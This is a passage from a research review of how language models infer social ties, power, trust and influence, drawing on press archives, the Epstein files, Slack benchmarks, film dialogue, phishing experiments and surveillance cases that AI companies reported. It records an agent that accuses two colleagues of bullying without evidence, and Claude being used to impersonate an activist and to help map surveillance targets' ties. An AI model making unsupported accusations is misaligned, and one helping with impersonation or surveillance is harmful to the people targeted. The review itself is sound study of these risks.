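The German figures are for the largest model tested, which received the names and possible matches in advance. The Polish test used a different model and covered every step, so the difference between the rows has several possible causes. F1 on the Polish articles fell to 35.2% when the relation also had to have the right label.

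These scores do not measure whether the system linked each name to the right person, got the date right, or correctly marked the relation as friendly or hostile. They can also count correct answers as errors, because the annotators' answer key lacked about a quarter of the relations that the system correctly found in the Polish articles.

On 20 Polish articles, clearer definitions of the relation types raised precision from 43.7% to 55.8% and recall from 32.2% to 41.8%. The model then checked each of its claims against the article and deleted unsupported ones, which raised precision to 72.1% but lowered recall to 38.5%.

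Solovev and Lasser then processed 300,000 Austrian and 500,000 Polish articles. Among 18 leading politicians in the Polish network, relations between the two main rival camps were 97% to 99% negative. Across all five political camps, ties within a camp were 5.8 times as likely to be positive as ties between camps. The Austrian data showed a party's rise and break-up and its politicians' later moves, although that part of the analysis relied on which party the press mentioned alongside each person.

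A system that misses half the relations in an article can still reproduce national politics well, partly because many relations appear in more than one article. If it has a 49% chance of catching a relation each time an article reports it, and the chances are independent, it will catch a relation that appears in five articles about 97% of the time. It is therefore much better at finding famous rivalries than a relationship that one local paper mentioned once. The researchers also corrected the networks before comparing them with the historical record, and the patterns they compared were already well known. Their results support using such a network to study broad patterns, but they are weak evidence that it would reveal an unknown tie.

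The system did badly on formal positions, the closest thing in this study to rank. When the researchers compared the offices it assigned to Austrian politicians with Wikidata, only 18.5% of the person-office pairs matched. Many of the labels were too general, and the models often listed people as holding offices they had only run for.

### The Epstein files

The largest recent case involves the records of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in prison in 2019. The US Department of Justice released a collection of them on 30 January 2026. According to *The New York Times*, it ran to about three million PDF pages and included 1.1 million emails, about 200,000 pictures and over 1,000 recordings. The House Oversight Committee had also released emails.

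The Epstein Document Network Explorer is an online tool that displays relationships that language models extracted from the committee's emails. A user can select a person, click a relationship and read the document it came from. According to the tool's description, reproduced in beSpacific's *Welcome to the Epstein Document Network Explorer*, some errors and omissions are likely, and users are invited to check each relationship themselves.

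*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of tool, which *The New York Times* built for its reporters. A reporter asks a question in plain English, and a language model turns it into database searches of the released files, the newspaper's own archive and other outlets' headlines about Epstein. The model then writes a report that cites the documents and identifies information missing from earlier coverage.

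This system gathers the evidence about a person or a pair of people when somebody asks, rather than building one network in advance. Reporters used it to list who appeared alongside a given person, to map the relationships around a name and to build timelines of contact between two people. More than 100 journalists asked 4,500 questions between the launch on 9 February and mid-June, and the answers contributed to at least 20 published articles. The newspaper told its reporters not to trust the system's statistics and to verify every finding against the original documents, and most leads failed that check.

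Nguyen and colleagues tested only the part of the system that detects duplicate pages and did not score its answers about relationships. Detecting duplicates matters because the release contains many copies, and a program that counts documents will record five contacts instead of one if the same email appears five times. The detector compares the text and appearance of each page with those of its closest match. From one annotator's judgments of 400 pairs of pages, the researchers estimated that the detector catches 86% of exact duplicates but that only 28% of the pages it flags are exact duplicates.

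The detector flagged about 630,000 pages, of which around 450,000 were probably not exact copies. Some were the same form filled in on different dates, or the same page with different parts blacked out. The researchers give an example search that skips flagged pages, and a search like this could miss the only version of a page where a name is legible. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that pairs of near-identical pages are valuable and suggest using the detector to find them.

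### Being named is not a relationship

A network that linked everyone named in the same file would be badly misleading, and *Him Too?* (Gertsberg, Pagel and Volkova, 2026) gives figures that show how much. The study searched about 1.3 million documents for the names of everyone who had been a chief executive or director of a US public company between 2006 and 2019. It then used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to separate direct communication and meetings with Epstein from incidental mentions.

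| Group | People | Share of those searched |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives and directors searched for | 92,698 | 100% |
| Name appears in at least one document | 13,450 | 14.5% |
| At least five documents record direct contact | 841 | 0.9% |

The 841 people are about 6% of those whose names appear. Others may also have had contact, since the last row leaves out people with fewer than five such documents and people with very common surnames. Contact is not evidence of wrongdoing. The files include schedules, court papers, visitor logs and email attachments, and a name can appear in any of them for ordinary reasons.

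Some of the matches are different people with the same name. The researchers had the directors' names but not their email addresses, and most of the addresses in the files are blacked out, so they excluded anyone with one of the 100 most common American surnames from their main analysis. Their findings held when a second model, DeepSeek, did the classification, but two models can easily make the same mistake about a shared name.

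The problem grows when one document names many people. One file in the collection lists Epstein's meetings for a month and mentions 20 of the executives and directors. Linking every pair of them would create 190 ties, although they might have come on different days and never met. A program that read the schedule correctly would record at most 20 ties, each between Epstein and one other person.

Two people can also share a contact without knowing each other. Linking all 841 people who had contact with Epstein to one another would create 353,220 ties. Gertsberg and colleagues deliberately use links through Epstein to study connections between companies, and adding these links makes their network of large companies' boards nearly eight times as dense. That increase measures potential connections through one person and doesn't show which directors knew or trusted one another.

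### Closeness from message counts

Some researchers have studied the Epstein emails without reading them. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) examines ego networks, which consist of one person and that person's contacts. It uses the Enron archive and structured data from Jmail, a website that presents the Epstein emails in the style of a Gmail inbox.

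The researchers were looking for a pattern that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar described. People tend to be in touch with about 5 contacts at least weekly, 15 at least monthly, 50 at least every six months, and 150 at least yearly, with each group including the ones before it. They counted how many emails a person sent to each contact in a year and grouped the contacts with similar counts.

At Enron, the researchers found groups of about 5, 15 and 50 people, plus an inner group of about 3, but no group of 150. They suggest this is because work email captures colleagues rather than a person's whole social life. The main results come from employees whose contacts fell into exactly five groups, which was the most common number in 2001 but applied to only 30 of the 156 active employees.

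The method did not work on Jmail at first. Epstein's account handled more than 20 times as many messages a day as the average Enron mailbox in the study, so the usual thresholds placed far too many people in the inner groups. The researchers then multiplied all the thresholds by 17, and a pattern like Dunbar's appeared. They chose this factor based on how often Epstein wrote to his fifth most frequent contact. With the new thresholds, a contact needed about 900 emails a year to belong to the innermost group.

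The choice of scale largely guarantees an innermost group of about five, so only the outer groups are a real test of the pattern. To check that the groups were not just a product of Epstein's own habits, Di Cursi and colleagues also counted the emails his contacts sent him. People he wrote to more often also wrote to him more often, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.95 in 2016 to 2018. But people tend to answer their email, so many purely practical exchanges would show the same pattern. They also had no independent record of whom Epstein was close to.

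### Ties that a model expects to find

A language model also starts with expectations about who knows whom, some of which come from its training data. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked three models to name the co-authors of 1,596 researchers from memory, with no documents or web access. The researchers came from ten academic fields and eight world regions, and half had many citations while half had few.

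DeepSeek R1, the best of the three, scored 0.70 for the highly cited researchers and 0.35 for the others against OpenAlex, a large database of publications. These figures overstate how many co-authors the model could name correctly, because the study compared only surnames, accepted loose matches ("Yang" would count as "Wang"), and left out lists that the databases did not support. With the strictest matching tried, the scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, so the relative gap between the two groups was wider.

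An earlier study by the same researchers, *Measuring biases in AI-generated co-authorship networks* (2025), compared computer scientists by gender and ethnicity. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral tended to be more accurate for people with Asian or White names, especially among less prominent researchers. Their accuracy did not differ significantly by gender.

Facts that a model memorized in training can contaminate a test of relation extraction. A model that reads an article about two famous people may report a tie it memorized, and the answer may be correct even though the article does not support it. The model has no such memorized facts about unknown people, so a score based on famous people could overstate how well it extracts ties between unknown ones.

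A model's expectations about what sort of people become friends can also distort the network it builds. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) examines homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. The researchers invented 50 Americans, described by gender, age, ethnicity, religion and party, and asked six models to decide who would be friends. In the most realistic version, the model played each person in turn and could see the friendships formed so far. The researchers compared the share of ties between people of different parties with the share expected by chance.

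In that version, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 66% fewer ties between parties than would be expected by chance. When it could not see the existing friendships, it produced 82% fewer. Real Twitter connections included 47% fewer ties between parties than chance. In a group of 25 Democrats and 25 Republicans, 51% of random ties would cross party lines. A 47% reduction, as on Twitter, would lower this to about 27%, and the 66% reduction in the model's more realistic version would lower it to about 17%. GPT-4o and the larger Llama model produced no ties between the parties.

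Party mattered most even when the researchers shuffled the other characteristics so they no longer correlated with party. Adding hobbies did not help, because the model gave Democrats interests such as "social justice" and Republicans "conservative politics". For ethnicity and religion, the models seemed to make the opposite mistake, producing too little homophily.

Because these networks were invented, they do not measure how often a model would make the same mistake when reading real documents. The risk is greatest where the documents contain little information and the model has to guess. For example, a model that guessed two people's politics from their posts and then used the guess as evidence of friendship would be relying on its own assumption twice.

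The assumption would be especially misleading for trust. Chang and colleagues also used an isolation index, which measures how much more contact conservatives have with other conservatives than liberals have with conservatives. An earlier survey put the index at 0.168 among people at work and 0.303 among people whom respondents trusted. In the model's more realistic networks, it was 0.530.

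## Language models judging power, trust and informal roles in conversation

A network extracted from documents can show that two people met or argued, but colleagues learn much of what they know about one another by seeing how people behave over months of conversation. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of whether current models can pick up such patterns. It simulates a workplace on Slack, a messaging service that sorts conversations into channels, and some of its questions ask who avoids work, takes credit or leaves a colleague out.

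### Planted behaviour in a Slack workspace

The workspace has 15 channels and about 3,000 messages about research projects, with links to 14 code repositories and nine shared documents. People played the project leads, and AI coding agents played research assistants who reported to them and did real programming work. People wrote about 35% of the messages themselves and substantially rewrote another 35%. This let the researchers build a realistic archive without exposing anyone's private messages.

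Twenty of the 140 tasks test what Li and colleagues call circumstance inference. An AI agent has to name the people who fit a described situation, such as one person free-riding or two collaborators agreeing on something offline without telling a third. The other 120 tasks cover searching, summarising and recognising questions that have no valid answer.

For each of the 20 tasks, the researchers chose the answer first and then edited a copy of the workspace to fit it. To make Bob a free-rider, for example, they made other people the senders of messages that reported results, added vague, non-committal messages from Bob, and reduced his part in discussions of the work. No single message shows that Bob is a free-rider, so the agent has to notice a pattern across many conversations.

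Each agent tried every task three times, and another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. The researchers checked 264 of its grades and agreed with 95.8%. Three people who had not helped build the benchmark also did the tasks and were allowed to use AI tools.

| | Circumstance inference | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.3% | 73.7% |
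| People with AI tools | 75% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 27.5% |

The best scores are far above chance. Among ten people, there are 90 possible pairs of wrongdoer and victim, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

The models' lead over people is much less certain, because 20 tasks are very few. The usual 95% margin of error for a score of 83.3% is

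1.96 × √(0.833 × 0.167 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.16,

or about 16 percentage points either way. A different set of 20 similar tasks could easily have produced a score of 70%. The human score has its own margin, of about 19 points. Repeating each task three times reduces these margins somewhat. But even if the model and the people had each made 60 independent attempts, the margin on the difference between them would be about 14 points, and the actual difference is 8. The gap between the best systems and Claude Haiku 4.5 is too large to be explained this way.

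Planting the behaviour gives the researchers an answer key, which is hard to get for informal relationships. However, they chose how many signs to plant and how obvious to make them. In a real office, someone who goes quiet on Slack may be ill or doing work that leaves no trace there. The research assistants in the simulation were AI agents, so their messages did not reflect real loyalties or grudges. The scores therefore show that the best models can find a planted pattern in a long archive, but not how often they would be right about real colleagues.

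All 20 tasks also have someone to find, so they do not measure how often a model would accuse an innocent person when a manager wrongly suspects a free-rider.

### Patterns that a keyword search misses

In the main test, agents looked up messages with search and reading tools like Slack's own. Li and colleagues also gave seven of the systems the whole archive as files. All seven did better on circumstance inference, by 14.5 points on average, while the average gain across all four categories was 7.9 points. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 73.3% to 85.0%, the highest score any system achieved on these tasks.

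The likely reason is that the agents read more with files. With the Slack-style tools, they used about half of their calls to search for keywords and 27% to read message histories. With files, they used 30% to search and 59% to read. Someone who avoids work rarely writes a message about it, so an agent that relies on keywords can miss the evidence.

In one case, the agent was asked who on the team was reluctant to take on work, often unavailable or rather irresponsible. It declined to name anyone because it found no message containing those words, although one person had turned down tasks, gone silent for days and missed deadlines.

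Some agents also relied on message counts when asked who had contributed most to a project. But the most frequent poster may just be running experiments on a system that a quieter colleague designed. The same mistake would distort a map of influence by making the colleague whose design everyone depends on look unimportant.

A third failure shows how a model can accuse the wrong people. The agent had to name a team member who kept dismissing a colleague's results in a way that felt targeted, and to name that colleague. The right answer was that Ryan was doing this to Marcus. Ryan questioned Marcus's results after Marcus posted them, but did not do the same to Brandon. The agent had to compare how Ryan treated different colleagues to see this, because one sceptical question about a result is normal in research.

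After more than 120 steps, the agent instead named Chris and Alex. Chris had repeatedly found bugs in Alex's code and described them sharply. The agent had noted that these exchanges looked like normal code review and that it had found no clear case of targeting. It still named the pair because it reasoned that the pattern must exist if, according to the question, someone had raised a concern. In a real company, that answer would have falsely accused Chris of bullying Alex.

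More reasoning generally helped. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 50% to 75% on circumstance inference between low and high reasoning effort, and GPT-5.5 rose from 45% to 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55% at low effort, 45% at medium and 60% at high. Each task is worth five points, so changes as small as Sonnet's mean little.

### What real colleagues know

Real workplace messages have no planted answers to check a model against, so researchers have to ask the people who wrote them. Watanabe and Ishimaru did this for the 27,188 Slack messages mentioned earlier, which 43 people at a company wrote between 2017 and 2024. They tested expertise rather than ties, but expertise is one source of informal influence because people often follow the advice of whoever knows most.

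Each model read the messages from the channels a person belonged to and listed skills and technical terms. It judged whether the person knew each term, might know it or had given too little evidence to tell. The researchers averaged these judgements across channels. The 27 participants then rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest average error, the 21 points already reported. The two Claude models were off by 27 and 28 points, and the three OpenAI models by about 33. If the self-ratings were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would give an average error of about 26 points. On that assumption, Gemini did only a little better than a constant answer, and the OpenAI models did worse.

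Participants wrote between 3 and 10,819 messages each, and estimates tended to be poor for people who had written very little. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that further messages helped so little because many Slack messages are acknowledgements, small talk or scheduling, and because people know things they never mention at work. In the simulated workspace, by contrast, the researchers had added messages specifically to reveal the answer.

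Some of the error may also come from the self-ratings. A modest expert and an overconfident beginner could give themselves the same score, and a model that correctly told them apart would be scored as less accurate. Participants rated only the terms that the models had extracted, so the scores do not count expertise that the models missed.

### Power between film characters

Researchers can use films to study power between people without exposing anyone's private conversations. Atif and colleagues chose films about everyday situations and had native speakers label 38 French scenes and 62 Egyptian Arabic ones. The resulting dataset, SocLens, has 15,836 labels.

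The labels cover each character's background and emotions, the kinds of power the character has, the relations between each pair of characters, and the setting. Annotators labelled each pair's relations in both directions. They also recorded some judgements twice, once from the character's point of view and once from the annotator's, because the two may differ, as when a son thinks he is his father's equal but the audience can see that he is not.

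The scheme has seven kinds of power, and a character can have several:

- **Coercive** power comes from the ability to punish.
- **Reward-based** power comes from the ability to give benefits.
- **Legitimate** power comes from a formal position or accepted authority.
- **Expert** power comes from knowledge or skill.
- **Referent** power comes from personal qualities that others admire or trust.
- **Informational** power comes from control of important information.
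- **Ideological** power comes from shared beliefs or values.

Six systems labelled the same scenes using the dialogue, a description of the scene and a summary of the film so far, and two also received the video. The table compares how well the text version of Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the annotators with how well the annotators agreed with each other. The scores correct for chance agreement.

| | French: Gemini | French: annotators | Arabic: Gemini | Arabic: annotators |
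|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship category (family, social or professional) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Specific relationship | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Whether they know each other | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Difference in social status | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Difference in power | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Gemini came close to human agreement on what the relationship was, but not on who had more power. The last two rows use the character's point of view. From the annotator's point of view, the French figures for power were the same, but the Arabic gap was narrower, at 0.28 against 0.38. None of the other systems did much better on power.

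The annotators had an advantage over text-only models because they could watch the scenes. The video version of Gemini scored about the same on power as the text-only models, with 0.33 in French and 0.20 in Arabic, but this comparison is weak because it gave usable labels for only 55.7% of the items and often skipped scenes with children.

When a model's label differed from the annotators' label of coercive or reward-based power, the model had most often chosen legitimate authority. A model with this tendency could describe an intimidating manager as simply doing a manager's job, and a map of the organisation would then show people's fear as normal respect for rank.

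The instructions given to the models may have contributed to this. Their definition of legitimate power used a mother making rules for her children as an example, which could make parental control look legitimate by default. The annotators also had trouble separating legitimate power from coercion. In a film about an abusive father, one annotator saw paternal authority where the other saw coercion.

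Referent power, the kind closest to personal influence, was the most disputed. In 23% of cases, the annotators disagreed about whether a character had referent power or no identifiable power, compared with 9% for legitimate power. Even people who could see and hear the characters agreed more about formal authority than about personal influence.

Models also sometimes gave a label when the evidence was too weak to support one. In the Egyptian scenes, they inferred characters' religion from common expressions such as "inshallah" (God willing), where annotators often left the answer blank. An expression that almost everyone in a culture uses is poor evidence about any one speaker. Polite or deferential phrases can mislead a model about rank in the same way.

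### When people disagree about the answer

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on a model's score. Suppose each scene has two possible readings, and each annotator independently picks the more common one 80% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on 68% of scenes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always picks the more common reading will agree with each of them on 80%. In the French scenes, Gemini agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other on whether two characters' goals were aligned (0.70 against 0.65).

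Human disagreement therefore cannot fully explain Gemini's low scores on power. If Gemini had labeled the French scenes as another trained native speaker would, its agreement with the annotators should have been around 0.57 rather than 0.32. However, each language had only two annotators, and they had attended the same two-hour training, which may have taught them to apply the labels in similar ways.

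What counts as a mistake also depends on the question. A film character has no life outside the film, so there may be no fact about the character's power beyond what viewers can reasonably infer. Real influence does not depend on what observers think. In the invented exchange about the supplier contract, Marta either would or would not have let the contract go ahead without Lena's advice, and readers of the emails could be wrong about which. A model that agrees with those readers has shown only that it can recognise how power appears to people.

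### Conversations that do not name the relationship

Family and working relationships are easier to identify partly because people mention them. Someone who says "Dad" or "my boss" may reveal the relationship immediately, and it stays the same for the rest of the conversation. Relationships are much harder to identify without such clues.

Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are They to Each Other?*, used 607 recorded conversations between real people whose relationships were known. From transcripts, GPT-5 mini correctly classified whether two speakers knew each other 67.7% of the time. Always answering "familiar" would have been right 72.7% of the time, because that share of the pairs knew each other. Among pairs who knew each other, the model correctly identified 62.6% of friends, 25.5% of romantic partners and 2% of family members.

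Several methods had copies of the model debate or compete. The best of them raised accuracy on the first question to 71.2%, still below that simple rule. Comparing accuracy alone is harsh on the model, since the rule would never identify a stranger. But the results still fall far short of the near-human agreement on relationship categories in films, where dialogue and summaries often make relationships clear to the audience.

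People also found the transcripts difficult. Nine annotators read a sample of 50 conversations and judged familiarity correctly 70.6% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.21. On the same sample, GPT-5 mini scored 76% without any debate, while always answering "familiar" would have scored 74%.

GPT-5.4 did worse with more reasoning, identifying the specific relationship for 32.8% of acquainted pairs at low reasoning effort and 25.5% at the highest. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends less on long chains of deduction than on combining faint clues from different parts of a conversation. An agent in the Slack workspace can use extra effort to open more channels and compare more people, but a model that already has the whole transcript cannot find more evidence and may read too much into what is there.

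In *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 26 models and panels of about 90 people judged from 20-second clips whether two people had met before. The clips came from 96 pairs, half of them already acquainted, and guessing would be right half the time. All the pairs were playing the same ice-breaker game, with questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic of conversation gave few clues.

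| What the judges received | Best model | Majority vote of people |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| Sound | 66.7% | 63.5% |
| Video with sound | 66.7% | 71.9% |

With transcripts alone, neither the people nor any of the models did reliably better than guessing. Both did better with audio, but only the people improved further with video. The differences between the best model and the people were too small to be statistically reliable.

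The best models got their scores by often answering "strangers". With video, the top model recognised 91.7% of strangers but only 41.7% of acquaintances, while the majority vote among people was much more balanced. A model with this tendency would leave many real ties off a map of social structure.

Twenty seconds of speech is only a few sentences, so writing style may still be useful in a large archive. The way people mirror each other's common words also revealed status only when researchers averaged over many exchanges. But the result does suggest that a model reading a short public conversation will rely heavily on what people talk about, and may have little else to use if they avoid mentioning their relationship.

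### Trust in invented dialogues

Trust is even harder to judge, because people have good reasons to hide it. Colleagues who distrust each other often remain polite, and people who trust each other completely may exchange only short practical messages. The best evidence is often a risk someone takes, such as handing over an important task without checking the result.

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, made a small first attempt to test whether language models can judge trust in conversation. They invented five conversations between a professor and Alex, who hopes to do a PhD. Alex first presents a rough research idea, later misses deadlines, and finally decides to leave for a job in industry. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 a definition of trust and asked about each person's goals, willingness, competence and sense of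 safety, and how much the two trusted each other.

Debnath and colleagues published scores from 0 to 3 for how closely each model's answers about two of the conversations matched the first author's. Six of the eight answers about the level of trust scored 3. Mixtral got 1 for the conversation about missed deadlines, and Gemma 2 got 2 for the first meeting. GPT-4o did best overall, but in one answer it wrongly reported that the professor had asked Alex for a clear methodological approach.

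The high scores are weak evidence that models can infer hidden trust. In the conversation about missed deadlines, the professor openly doubts Alex's ability to work independently and tells him that "Trust is built on results", so a model can give the right answer by summarising the professor's words. The answer key also came from one person, who knew how the story was meant to go.

During their analysis, the researchers realised that one question did not specify who was trusting whom. They did not deduct marks from models that answered in only one direction. This was fair to the models, but it means the test did not measure whether they could distinguish the two directions, which often differ in real workplaces.

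A follow-up paper, *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026), compared the internal representation of trust in an older open model, GPT-J-6B, with the model's representations of related concepts from five theories of human trust. The closest match was the theory of the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, which also underlies the pilot study. This shows that the model associates trust with some of the concepts that theorists do, but not that it can tell who trusts whom.

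### Informal roles in real teams

Influence is also hard to infer from a conversation, because a transcript cannot show what people would have done otherwise. If a team adopts Ana's plan after she argues for it, she may have persuaded everyone, or they may have already agreed. An observer can learn Ana's job title from one mention, but would need to see several decisions to judge her influence, including some where the others initially disagreed with her.

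Team members can often help identify who has informal influence, because they have seen many of the team's decisions. In *TIDES*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) followed 12 student project teams at Korean universities for up to 12 weeks and recorded 88 meetings. The students, who were working for real grades, rated their teammates after each meeting on dominance, sociability and focus on the task. The researchers converted these ratings into roles such as coordinator, critic and problem solver. Nobody had assigned these roles, so the ratings reflect informal influence much more closely than a job title does.

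The researchers mainly tested whether models could predict who would speak next. After training on all but two teams, a small model was right 64.5% of the time on those two. A rule based only on the current speaker scored 50.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.3% without special training. Telling the small model each person's role raised its score by only 0.3 points.

Knowing who usually speaks after whom is useful for an AI assistant in a meeting, but it does not show whose objection would change the plan. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to predict changes in people's roles from their conversations. Their data could already support a simpler test, in which a model reads a meeting transcript and names who teammates rated most dominant.

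## Who uses such maps, and what harm is documented

Most tests so far have relied on old archives, volunteers or invented people. Evidence of real use comes mainly from AI companies, which publish details of some of the accounts they ban. Their reports show that governments and contractors have used language models to study people's ties. The evidence that ties matter for fraud comes mostly from experiments, and in the most detailed one the victims were language models.

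### Impersonation and fraud

Phishing is an attempt to trick someone, usually by email, into clicking a harmful link, opening a file or giving away information. The sender often pretends to be somebody else. In the invented exchange about the supplier contract, Owen would probably obey an order from Marta to release a payment, but he would be more likely to tell Lena about a mistake. A fraudster who knew this could impersonate Marta to get a payment released, or Lena to learn about a mistake. A wrong guess could ruin the attempt, since an order from someone with no authority over Owen would make him suspicious.

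Attackers exploited social ties long before they had language models. *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) describes a 2007 study in which phishing emails that impersonated a friend succeeded more than four times as often as conventional ones. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) lists eight real attack campaigns, and in three of them the attackers studied their targets' networks of contacts.

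Personal details can make a message persuasive even without information about social ties. Miyamoto and colleagues also describe an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which an AI system looked up facts about people online, such as their jobs and interests, and wrote and sent each person a phishing email. 54% of recipients clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic scam emails had a 12% click rate. The experiment had 101 participants in four groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the 54% is about 20 points either way, so the AI and expert emails may not be equally effective. The gap between personalised and generic emails is too large to be due to chance.

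Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, tested the value of particular ties. They built a simulated office from the Enron archive, in which a language model played each of 149 employees using that person's past emails and a job profile. Some simulated employees became attackers and sent colleagues phishing emails from their own accounts, as if a criminal had hijacked the accounts. The recipients had instructions to watch for phishing. The table shows how well the recipients told phishing from ordinary email, measured by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

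| Recipient of the phishing email | AUC |
|---|---|
| A random colleague | 0.81 |
| The colleague the attacker wrote to most | 0.73 |
| A teammate | 0.62 |
| The attacker's direct subordinate | 0.56 |
| A contact in another unit | 0.52 |
| A subordinate's subordinate | 0.46 |

Simulated recipients did no better than guessing when the email came from their boss's boss. When the attacker wrote to a frequent contact, seeing ten earlier emails lowered the recipients' AUC from 0.87 to 0.73. A supporting message from a second hijacked account lowered it to 0.60, but adding more accounts did not reduce it further.

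In this simulation, knowing the relationship seems to have made a real difference. But each relationship type had only 100 phishing emails from ten attackers, and the people changed from one type to the next. A real employee could also phone the boss to check. The scores measure whether the recipient fell for the email, not whether the attacker had identified the relationship correctly. An attacker who controls a colleague's mailbox can also see far more than someone who has only public traces.

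Casoria and Romano's system read the public Facebook and LinkedIn profiles of 14 cybersecurity professionals, who then checked the results. It extracted facts such as jobs and qualifications with an F1 of 97.3%, at a cost of 14 to 18 cents per person. The participants rated its inferences about them, such as their interests and communication style, an average of 4.73 out of 5. People may be generous when they rate a plausible description of themselves, so this rating is weaker evidence than the F1 score.

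Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 12 questions about how someone might approach them, and the system tried to predict the ranking. The researchers did not send anyone a deceptive message. The system picked the participant's first choice about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A system could beat random guessing by always picking the answer most people prefer, so that would have been a harder comparison. Predictions about communication style were better than those about interests.

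Casoria and Romano's framework includes mapping a person's contacts and the hierarchy within a group, but their experiment tested neither. The experiment measures how exposed an individual is, and an organisation could use it to warn its own staff. It does not show that the system could work out whom those people obey or trust.

Fraudsters who approach strangers may not need such maps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to work more efficiently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot. In both cases, the model's obvious benefit was handling a lot of text cheaply.

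One documented political case did exploit existing ties. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group copied a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then talk to his contacts, who apparently did not know they weren't talking to him. The operation also analysed about 52,000 messages from these conversations to profile dozens of people in Iran. Claude's role was to imitate the activist, and it did not need to discover whom he knew because his contacts were already available.

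### Profiles as a defence

The same kind of profile can help catch an impostor. Miyamoto and colleagues designed a system to protect senior university staff from "whaling", which is phishing aimed at people with authority. It collects public information about an academic, including grants, co-authors and committee memberships, and lists situations an impostor could exploit. It then adds internal information, such as who approves which decisions. When an email arrives, a language model compares the request with this profile, rates the risk and gives reasons for the rating, and the academic decides what to do.

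For example, a general spam filter may treat a message to an academic about a problem with a research grant as routine. The system can check whether the request matches the academic's responsibilities and the usual approval route, then suggest confirming it through another channel.

The researchers tried it on two academics, one of them an author of the paper, with a few sample emails. It flagged fake messages about research funds and IT, and rated an ordinary email with a newspaper article attached as low to moderate risk. They report no error rates and no comparison with a model that lacked the profile, so the trial does not show how much the profile helped. The model could use a map of formal authority, but the approval routes, which an outsider would find hardest to see, came from interviews.

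### Surveillance by governments and contractors

OpenAI's reports from 2025 and 2026 include several requests for help designing or promoting monitoring systems. In one 2025 case quoted by IT Brew (2025), a user who may have been in China asked for project plans for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. IT Brew notes that users making such requests had not put any monitoring into practice. Other accounts asked for help profiling dissidents, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

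OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that asked for an AI system to collect posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. The report also mentions Chinese government entities that wanted help with a proposal to track the travel of people labelled as Uyghur-related and high-risk. These cases show an intention to monitor people, but they are weak evidence that a model mapped anyone's relationships.

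Anthropic's 2026 report provides stronger evidence. It covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July, and several involved ties directly:

| People under surveillance | Use of ties | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria | Mapping networks and finding people with relatives in Xinjiang | Analysing group chats, writing and translating messages |
| Iranian opposition and diaspora | Network analysis of 155,216 tweets, which named 39 accounts | Analysing posts and building software |
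| Members of a private Telegram group of 244 people | Network analysis of the membership | Building the analysis tools |
| Mobile phone users in Mali | Inferring secret meetings | Designing and writing the software |

The operation in Syria shows most clearly how a person's ties can be used to pressure them. The actor, who Anthropic believes was aligned with the Chinese government, collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. It used Claude to help turn these into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of money problems, separation from their families or disillusionment. Relatives in Xinjiang mattered because the Chinese authorities could put pressure on them. The actor then tried to recruit people to report on Uyghur military units, offering to pay them.

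Language skills were at least as important in this case as the map of the group. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect for the actor, who did not speak Arabic, and translated the replies as they arrived. The map would have been little use without a way to talk to the group's members. Claude refused some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation.

A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude mainly to program a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform could infer secret meetings, identify people by voice across different SIM cards and produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Researchers had inferred ties from calls and locations years earlier, but now one person could build a national system. Because the platform ran on other models installed locally, Anthropic's ban did not stop it.

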